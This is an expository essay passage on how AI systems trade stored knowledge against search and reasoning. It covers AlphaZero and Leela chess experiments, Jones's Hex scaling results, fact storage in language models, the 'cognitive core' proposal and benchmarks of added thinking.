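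3. After 100 steps, the search has visited A 25 times, B 70 times and C 5 times, because the positions a few moves into B turned out to have higher values. The program plays B.
4. After the game, training adjusts the policy toward 25%, 70% and 5%, and the value toward the actual result.

The next time a similar position comes up, the policy will favor B immediately, and the search can start from there and find something even better. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that the loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so the choices it makes with search are worth learning from.

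This is close to Cattell's theory of how fluid ability builds crystallized ability. Search finds good moves, and training stores what it finds in the network's weights. Without training, the program would have to rediscover the same things in every game. It would also have little to guide its search or its evaluation of positions if the network weren't useful.

Search still helps after training has finished. On the scale DeepMind used for Go, AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 when it played its network's first choice and 5,185 when it searched. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison in chess, which included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Each program that searched made 400 search steps per move.

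| Program | Rating in their tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Leela's value output alone was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with search, so better knowledge replaced almost all of AlphaZero's 400 steps. But that didn't make search useless. It raised Leela's rating by another 440 points, nearly as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero's value output. (Playing by value alone isn't quite free of search either, since the program has to compare the positions after each legal move.)

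### Exchanging training for search

Jones measured how much search it takes to replace a given amount of learned knowledge in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He chose Hex because he could make it harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared them with a program that plays perfectly.

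With search fixed at 64 positions per move, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points until play approached perfection. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. More search made each network stronger up to a point, after which the program needed a better network to improve.

On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute. More generally, multiplying training compute by T divides the search compute needed by about T^1.18 (since 10^1.18 ≈ 15). To play equally well while looking at one position instead of 64, a program would need about 34 times as much training compute.

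Which of the two is cheaper depends on how much the program will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzed some of Jones's data, gives the cost of searching one position as about 4.12 million arithmetic operations for one of his networks. A 64-position search then costs about 264 million operations per move. Suppose training took 10¹⁵ operations. Training ten times as long would cost another 9 × 10¹⁵ and save about 246 million per move, so it would pay off after roughly 37 million moves. A program that plays less than that should search more instead. (This assumes that the network stays the same size, since a larger one would make every searched position more expensive.)

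Jones had expected compute to improve play much more when used for search than for training, because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. Small games may unusually favor training, since their positions resemble one another. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly smooth gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are small games too.

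His exchange rate also doesn't cleanly compare knowledge with reasoning. Most of the training compute in AlphaZero's method goes to searching during practice games, and adjusting the weights uses much less. A large part of the trade is therefore between searching during training and searching during the actual game.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues took this trade to an extreme. They collected positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion scores. At 50 milliseconds per score, this amounts to about 24 years of search on one machine. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

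The resulting program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It can't have solved them by memorizing the positions, since only 1.33% of them appeared in its training data. But the program still depended on search that Stockfish had done beforehand, because training had stored an approximation of the results in its weights.

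The network had a rating of 2,299 in the researchers' tournament, 412 points below the Stockfish settings that had supplied its training data. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because when several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the network's rating includes a little help from search.

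Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network trained on scores from an earlier version of the program, which relied on human rules of thumb. The network is fast because each move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it. A larger network might evaluate each position more accurately but would leave time to examine fewer positions, so the most accurate evaluation function is not necessarily the best one for a program that searches.

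Some positions favor knowledge so strongly that even a fast search has trouble. In a *fortress*, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the opponent can't ever make progress. A search that only counts pieces may have to look dozens of moves ahead to detect this lack of progress. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024) show a position in which their network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluates the game as a draw.

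### Whether the networks look ahead internally

A program that does no explicit search might still look ahead inside its network, just as a language model can add two numbers without writing any steps. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each solution included at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

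Leela's network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares as it computes. Jenner and colleagues replaced the information for the follow-up move's destination square with information from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing the information for almost any other square had a much smaller effect. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity, and it identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

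This is good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. But the researchers picked puzzles likely to require looking ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network does so in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth half-move and weaker ones of the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a person usually examines lines of play one after another.

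In another position, White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Any program that searched even one half-move ahead would have found the checkmate. A small amount of explicit search can therefore correct mistakes that remain after extensive training.

Leela's network sometimes favors the right move partway through its computation but ends up choosing another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network favored after each of its 15 layers, the successive stages of that computation. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Of these solutions, 87.3% involved giving up material, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves.

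The network's look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding it. To test this, they shifted the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The same change made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, so the preference isn't simply a defect. Most of the overriding takes place in the last layer, which also raised the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268.

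Explicit search can correct the error too. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If such positions had come up often in training, the network would probably have learned to play them correctly.

These experiments make it hard to describe a searchless program's skill as purely stored knowledge. Its weights store, among other things, a method for looking a few moves ahead, which the network applies to positions it has never seen. The skill still counts as crystallized under Cotton-Barratt's definition, because the program uses a single pass through the network for each evaluation.

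### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Much of Richard Sutton's case against building in human knowledge comes from games. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a program improves results at first, but the approach eventually stops improving and can even hold back progress. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he argues, the breakthroughs come later from general methods that can use far more of it.

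His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in computer Go spent decades trying to use human understanding so that their programs could search less. In his view, that work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search and learning on a large scale. He concludes that we should build machines that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

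Sutton names search and learning as two methods that can keep using more computation. He objects to people writing knowledge into a system themselves. Learning also gives a system knowledge, so his argument is not a case for reasoning over knowledge. The 1.2 million values in Logistello and the weights of AlphaZero are learned knowledge and examples of the approach he favors. His essay is consistent with the view that capable systems owe nearly all their ability to what they have learned.

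The evidence against relying on human knowledge is more mixed than Sutton's essay suggests. He credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search, but its designers said their improvements for the 1997 match focused more on its knowledge. Buro still chose Logistello's patterns by hand. Ruoss and colleagues report that their own networks performed worse than Leela's newer networks of similar size, which also used less computation. They attribute this to the Leela team adapting the design to chess.

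Sutton could reply that these gains are short-term, which his argument allows for, and that general methods will overtake them with enough computation. That may be right, but it makes the lesson hard to test over any fixed period. It also gives little guidance to a developer who has to finish a system next year on a limited budget.

### Why games are a special case

A chess or Go program has the exact rules of the game, so it can compute the position after any sequence of moves without error. No such simulator exists for a business plan or a medical treatment. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step prediction is entirely right about 60% of the time, and a 40-step prediction only 13%. Searching deeper then helps less, because more of the search goes to situations that will never occur.

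Games also end with a clear result, so AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and learn from who won, using only computation. MYCIN could not have improved by treating imaginary patients, because nothing in the program determined whether they would recover. Buro argued that Deep Blue's success offered little help with harder problems where programs can't search every possibility or where simple evaluations don't work.

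The most important difference between games and many other problems is that the rules of a game determine the best move in every position, so in principle enough search can replace any amount of chess knowledge. Mathematics is similar in some ways, since a program can check a formal proof without consulting the outside world. But many questions depend on facts that no amount of reasoning from known rules can supply. Even on a much faster computer, the chemistry program DENDRAL would have needed a new measurement to identify its molecule.

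## How language models store facts and methods, and whether the two can be separated

A language model can't work out from general principles when a particular museum opened, so it must either have the date stored in its weights or look it up. But it can work out 17 × 24 if its weights store a method for multiplying, even if that product never appeared in its training data. Both the date and the method are stored knowledge. If models store facts and methods in different weights, developers might be able to build a small model that keeps the methods and drops most of the facts.

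### How a network holds a fact

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer has two parts. The *attention* part adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and the *feed-forward* part then processes each token separately. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the information collected so far.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described the feed-forward part as a memory made of keys and values, an account that Li (2026) adopts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Each unit has a key, which is a pattern it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the vector when the pattern is present. In simplified form:

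output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the token's vector, each k is a key and each v is a value. The product x · k is large when the vector matches the key, and the function f turns weak matches into roughly zero.

If the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", attention first combines "Eiffel" and "Tower". Keys that match the combination respond, and their values add information about Paris, France and iron. In later layers, attention carries the information about the city to the last token, where it makes "Paris" the most probable continuation. This example is simplified, because a fact usually involves many units, each of which takes part in many other facts.

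Some of the best evidence for this account comes from experiments, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited specific facts in a model's memory by altering feed-forward weights in its middle layers.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit records a choice between two equally likely options. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts and found that they could store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 14 billion bits, which he estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

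How many facts fit in 14 billion bits depends on how many bits each fact takes. Li gives the example of a founding year. If about 500 years are plausible, picking the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ = 512. At that rate, 14 billion bits could hold about 1.6 billion founding years. A real model stores far fewer, because it also needs room for grammar and methods and because its training data rarely repeat a fact often enough. Allen-Zhu's models stored 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

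*How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by Morris and colleagues, puts the capacity of GPT-style models higher, at about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained the models on random sequences, which can only be memorized. When trained on real text, the models memorized until they reached capacity and then began to generalize. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store about 25 billion bits. If it were trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be only 0.0025 bits per token, so it would have to learn patterns that apply to many texts.

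The newest measurement is close to Allen-Zhu's. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could memorize a set of random facts without errors. Their largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each fact named one of these entities, which takes about 14 bits, so the whole set held about 700,000 bits. The network needed roughly 321,000 weights to memorize it, or about 2.2 bits per weight.

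Basareh and colleagues emphasize their finding that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with the length of its vectors. They suggest that language models may be able to store substantially more facts than earlier estimates indicate. But only 4,617 of the 321,000 weights were in the network's layers. The rest were in a table with a separate vector for each entity, which grew with every entity the researchers added. With all weights included, storage leveled off at a little over 2 bits per weight. Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary, so their tables can't grow like this, and the experiment didn't test whether the exponential growth would still occur with a table of fixed size.

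The same experiments show how a stored rule can save space. In one set of facts, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling" does. In another, a third of the facts followed from combining two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Networks could memorize these sets with shorter vectors than they needed for random facts, so they must have used the regularities. But this happened only when the researchers tuned the training carefully. When they adjusted just two training settings, as in some earlier studies, the regular facts took as much space as random ones. A network can therefore waste space on facts it could have derived.

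*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that a model's recall of real facts depends on both its size and how often the topic appears in training data. The additional facts that a larger model recalls are mostly about topics that few people write about.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Methods need storage too, but one method can answer many questions. The formula for the slope of a line, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), fits on one line of text, while a table of slopes for every pair of points with whole-number coordinates from 1 to 100 would need about 50 million entries.

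To find out which of these a model relies on, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to the training data. They asked each of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They then estimated each document's influence on an answer with a mathematical approximation of what retraining the model without that document would do. Actually retraining the model would be the surest way to measure this, but it would take far too much computation for 5 million documents.

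The answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents, compared with 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Many of the intermediate results were in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence.

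The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included a slope formula or code that computes a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers, whereas a document that helped with one factual question usually didn't help with another.

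Ruis and colleagues examined only a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample that contained the answers. The researchers think this unlikely because the documents they did find were clearly relevant. They also studied only simple mathematics, and similar formatting explains some of the overlap between questions. Still, the results fit the view that models reason by applying stored methods. On this view, reasoning depends less on having seen the particular problem but just as much on stored knowledge.

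### Separating narrow weights from shared ones

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025) tried to separate memorized material from general abilities in a model's weights. They estimated how much the model's predictions would worsen if its weights shifted slightly in various directions. Many tasks probably share a direction if shifting the weights along it harms predictions on many kinds of text, whereas a direction that affects only a few texts probably serves something narrow.

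They removed the narrow directions from three layers of a model with 7 billion weights and tested what remained.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation but hardly affected reasoning about rules or reading a supplied text. Arithmetic also got worse, which is surprising because most people would call it reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

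Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized sums or used a precise mechanism that little else relies on. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic found no memorized table of sums when it examined how one of its own models adds. Either way, the weights seem to divide by how widely the model uses them, which only partly matches the division between facts and reasoning. Facts differed in the same way, with accuracy barely changing on the largest cities of countries but falling by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

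The separation is also incomplete. Most of the factual knowledge survived, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

### Which layers do what

Some researchers have looked for knowledge and reasoning in different layers of a model. Yang and colleagues compared the activity in each layer when models were told to answer immediately and when they were told to think first. In two models, activity was similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and reason in the higher ones.

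That doesn't follow from the comparison alone. The two instructions ask the model to write different things, and the upper layers prepare the next token, so we would expect activity in those layers to diverge even if the model did no reasoning there. Yang and colleagues didn't change the activity in any layer to see which ability suffered.

Wang and colleagues show that such patterns can easily mislead. They recorded a model's activity on 24 benchmarks and found that the lower layers behaved differently from one benchmark to another. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank, and the new ordering of the benchmarks correlated at only 0.37 with the old one. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ reliably in these layers either before or after the change.

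The contrast was clearer in another of their tests. They trained a probe to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity before it began to answer, and compared the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common option. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the probe was more accurate by 69 percentage points on a science test, 22 on a biomedical test, 18 on a logic test and 11 on a mathematics test. In two other models, the probe's advantage almost vanished on logic and mathematics.

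We would expect this if a model can look up a fact before writing anything but has to work out a calculation step by step. A simple probe can also miss information that the network uses, so a low score doesn't show that the answer was absent. Wang and colleagues only observed the activity, so they make no causal claim. They also note that wrong options in mathematics tend to look more like the right one, which could produce some of the differences.

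### What improves as models grow

Yang and colleagues' other main finding is that larger models gain more in knowledge than in reasoning. One sentence in their conclusion states the opposite, but their abstract and results support the finding. The table gives their figures for a few of the 15 models (B means billions of weights).

| Model | Immediate accuracy | Change after thinking, in points | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
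|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | −3.9 | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | +1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | +7.9 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1% | +0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1% | +1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Phi 14B | 78.1% | +6.0 | 46.7% | 5.4% |

From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy without thinking rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from thinking rose by only 5.4. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that already answers 80% of the questions correctly has few errors left to fix. The share of wrong answers that a model corrects by thinking avoids this effect, but it also rose only a little. Even the small models' correction rates are less impressive than they look, since guessing again among four options would correct 25% of wrong answers. The biggest improvement with size was that thinking stopped changing right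 answers to wrong ones.

The most informative comparison is between Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B, a model of the same size that the same developer trained specifically to reason. QwQ scored slightly lower on immediate answers but corrected 54.6% of its errors, compared with 33.9% for Qwen. That difference is about five times the gain in Qwen's correction rate when it grew from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Phi 14B scored 3 points below LLaMA 70B, a model five times its size, on immediate answers, but almost 2 points above it after thinking. Training can apparently improve reasoning a great deal without making a model larger.

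Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they sorted benchmarks into knowledge and reasoning and tested 16 models. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more steadily with size than reasoning scores did, and some models with only 3 or 4 billion weights had competitive reasoning scores. These scores may overstate small models' ability, though. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell sharply for most models, and letting the models think before answering only partly prevented the drop. Some models had evidently been recognizing the right option rather than deriving it.

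Finished models of different sizes usually also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained their own models in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. Training compute is about 6 × weights × tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 1 billion weights on 1 billion tokens, or one with 250 million weights on 4 billion tokens.

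Roberts and colleagues looked for the best way to divide each of nine computing budgets between more weights and more training text. Using more weights worked better for factual questions, while using more text worked better for computer code, which they used to measure reasoning. At the smallest budget, they also varied how much of the text was factual or code. This changed the best model size for both skills, but when facts and code made up equal shares of the text, the best size was still larger for factual questions. They suspect that facts are harder to compress. Code is an imperfect measure of reasoning because programming also requires remembering many commands. Another limitation is that their largest models had only 8 billion weights.

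Li found no clear evidence that newer models store facts more compactly. His 1,400 questions range from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Across 93 models with published sizes, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights. On standard benchmarks, the number of weights needed for a given score has halved about every 3.5 months. If the same had been true of Li's questions, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

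Li partly built the link with model size into his test, because he dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Models that often refuse to answer also get scores that understate what they know. But neither problem seems likely to hide an improvement of 15 points a year. The standard benchmarks test both knowledge and reasoning, so progress on them isn't purely due to better reasoning, but it can hardly have come from storing obscure facts in less space.

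### The cognitive core

If reasoning fits into fewer and fewer weights and facts do not, a small model might reason well and look facts up. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called such a model a *cognitive core*. He described it as a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". The online essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed nearly the same thing a few weeks earlier. Commenters pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described a similar ideal of a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, a huge working context and access to many tools.

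One reason to separate facts from methods is cost. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, asks why a model looking for the most important email in someone's inbox should compute with weights that store the order of the kings of England. A small enough model could run on a phone all day for almost nothing. *A Technique of Pure Reason* adds that the separation could also help with safety, because a model that has to look up its facts leaves a readable record of what it is thinking about.

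Some large models already use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights. Li found that factual recall in such models follows the total number of weights more closely than the number used for each token. A developer can therefore add facts without adding much computation per token, but all the weights must still fit in memory, and a phone doesn't have enough.

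The main obstacle to building a core is that nobody knows how to teach a model to reason without also teaching it facts. According to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*, Karpathy blames the training data, which mixes examples of reasoning with knowledge. He expects large models to rewrite the data into a better form, so that eventually even a model with 1.5 billion weights could be smart. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a different approach, in which models first train on abstract data from simple algorithms. Adding as little as 0.1–0.3% more tokens of such data improved later training on language, code and mathematics. Those models still trained on ordinary text afterward, so the result doesn't show that a model can reason well without it.

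Goedecke doubts that facts and methods can be separated very far. People learn a method from concrete examples and only later apply it generally, so removing the examples might remove the method. He also cites research by Anthropic suggesting that larger models form broader concepts, such as "animal" in addition to "dog". If good reasoning needs broad concepts and those need many weights, a small core would reason worse however well its developers trained it. Merullo and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that a method can survive without the examples, since their model could still reason logically after losing much narrow material. But that material was in the training data when the model learned to reason, and the model kept most of its facts.

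### Knowing what to look up

A core would also need to find and use the right facts. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and used a search system to add five passages to each question. The passages raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models. But when the models had to choose the correct answer over wrong ones, larger and better-trained models gained more. A passage about the right topic can raise the probability of several options, and a model probably needs some knowledge to pick the one the passage supports.

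Looking up passages from a model's own training data helped it 72–92% as much as looking up new passages. Lookup therefore helps a model use knowledge it already has, as well as supplying what it lacks. All these models were small and none had special training in reasoning, so a true cognitive core might make better use of the passages.

The search system in that experiment ran automatically on every question. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system that connects a small model to a store of facts and also looks up every factual question automatically. Its designers considered letting the model answer from memory and look things up only when its confidence was low, but rejected this because small models are bad at predicting which questions they can answer correctly.

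Searching for facts works when the question names its subject, but less well when nobody has mentioned the important fact. For example, an engineer might ask a model to check a design that joins a copper fitting to a steel pipe. Two different metals in contact can corrode when wet, but the request doesn't mention corrosion. A model that has never learned about this risk has no particular reason to search for it.

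A good reasoner could make up for this by searching more widely, such as by looking up possible problems with every pair of parts. But a design with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs, and the reasoner would still have to judge which results matter. De Groot's chess masters had the same kind of advantage over weaker players because they knew which moves deserved a closer look. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a good external memory system turns recall into the easier task of recognition, but that a vast store with weak retrieval leaves the original problem unsolved.

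The objection is right that a core needs some knowledge, but it may need much less than a large model holds. To start the right search, it only has to store the fact that different metals can corrode each other. It can then look up which metals do and how fast. If a core stored a rough idea of a million topics at 100 bits each, it would need 50 million weights at 2 bits per weight, or 5% of a billion-weight model.

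Connections between topics could take far more storage. A million topics form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in 10,000 matters, the core has to store 50 million connections. Each connection needs about 20 bits to identify the other topic, so together they would fill 500 million weights, half the model. If one pair in a million matters, they would fill only 5 million weights. Rules that cover many pairs, such as the one about metals, would reduce the storage needed, but nobody has measured how many connections an expert relies on or how many of them follow from such rules.

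## What longer thinking adds to what a language model already knows

If a language model lacks something it needs for a problem, thinking longer may let it derive the missing piece or solve the problem without it. How well this works depends on how the model uses the extra computation, and probably on how much the problem resembles what it has already learned.

### Ways to spend more computation

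A model can spend more inference compute on a longer chain of thought or on many separate attempts. Multiple *agents* (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own) can also divide a problem and share what they find.

The benefit of separate attempts is the easiest to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, 100 attempts include a right answer about 63% of the time.

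Making many attempts at a problem is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A program that checks formal proofs almost never accepts a wrong one, but most checks are less reliable. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a check accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts won't raise that share. Without a check, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which fails whenever the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

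Multiplying inference compute by a fixed factor, such as 10, often improves performance by roughly the same amount each time, until performance levels off. A simple example shows why. Suppose a test has 100 problems. A model solves 20 of them with a probability of 1 in 10 per attempt, 20 with 1 in 100, 20 with 1 in 1,000 and 20 with 1 in 10,000. It can never solve the last 20, perhaps because they depend on facts it doesn't know. If a perfect checker recognizes every correct answer, the model solves about 15 problems with 10 attempts at each, 35 with 100, 55 with 1,000, 73 with 10,000 and 80 with 100,000. More attempts would not solve any of the last 20, but supplying a missing fact might let the model solve one immediately.

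Extra thinking can raise costs quickly. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, raising the effort setting from "xhigh" to "max" increased the average cost from $2.79 to $10.35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from $19.21 to $26.91 for its newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Where thinking helps and where it hardly does

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured what thinking adds on questions that most people find easy. Models answered 544 questions without tools, in 136 groups of four close variants. The main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

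Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on this measure without thinking, about 37% at low effort, and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort gave 78% of the total improvement, as we would expect if gains shrink with each added unit of compute.

The benefit also depended heavily on the kind of question. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about what is visible in a picture.

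The drop in mathematics looks large partly because the score requires 16 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, a fall from 97.5% to 55.1% would mean the error rate per attempt rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. Thinking therefore mostly prevents occasional mistakes on these easy questions.

Longer thinking probably helped so little with pictures because the models were missing information about the picture itself. If a model misses a key partly hidden in a bunch, writing more text about the keys won't reveal it. Misreading images caused 73% of all wrong answers in the test. Cropping or enlarging an image might have given the models more information to reason about, but they had no tools to do so.

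Some models scored much higher on vision than others without using more thinking tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision and averaged 204 thinking tokens per question across the whole test, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 47.9% and averaged 13,775. Companies count these tokens differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap in token use, so the difference in scores must come mainly from the networks themselves. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

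Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the standard version of a well-known puzzle even though a crucial detail was different. Stored knowledge can therefore lead a model to the wrong answer when a problem only looks familiar.

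### Chess positions at different distances from known play

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how models do as problems become less familiar. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on, but chess offers a good substitute, because databases record which positions come up in real games. The researchers made three sets of 500 positions:

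- *Common* positions had appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- *Nearby* positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and had never appeared in the database.
- *Random* positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much worse that move was than the engine's own choice. They measured this loss in hundredths of a pawn, capped it at 1,000, and scored illegal moves as a loss of 1,000. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5, some of which are calculated from the percentages they report.

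| | Common | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss with minimal thinking | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Average loss with moderate thinking | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Tokens used with moderate thinking | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |

With minimal thinking, GPT-5's legal moves in random positions were no better than legal moves chosen at random. The same was true of the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss fell by 70% in common positions but by only 6% in random, unfamiliar ones.

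Two newer models showed the same pattern at their lowest thinking settings. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of common positions, 8.2% of nearby ones and 51.6% of random ones. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Some of the moves counted as illegal, especially Claude's, were only badly written. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who understands them shouldn't break them more often in an unfamiliar one.

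They also report that each token of thinking helped less as positions became less familiar. Every 1,000 tokens reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% in common positions, 7.2% in nearby ones and 3.8% in random ones. They conclude that chains of thought mainly amplify memorized knowledge.

This measure exaggerates the difference because it divides the total percentage reduction, which cannot exceed 100%, by the number of tokens. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly in every random position, 17,000 tokens would have given it a score of only about 5.9% per 1,000. A fairer method is to assume that each 1,000 tokens removes a fixed share of the remaining loss. The shares are then about 35%, 15% and 6%, so thinking still helped least in random positions. In absolute terms, however, each 1,000 tokens removed more loss in random positions (about 32 hundredths of a pawn) than in common ones (about 12), because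 there was much more loss to remove.

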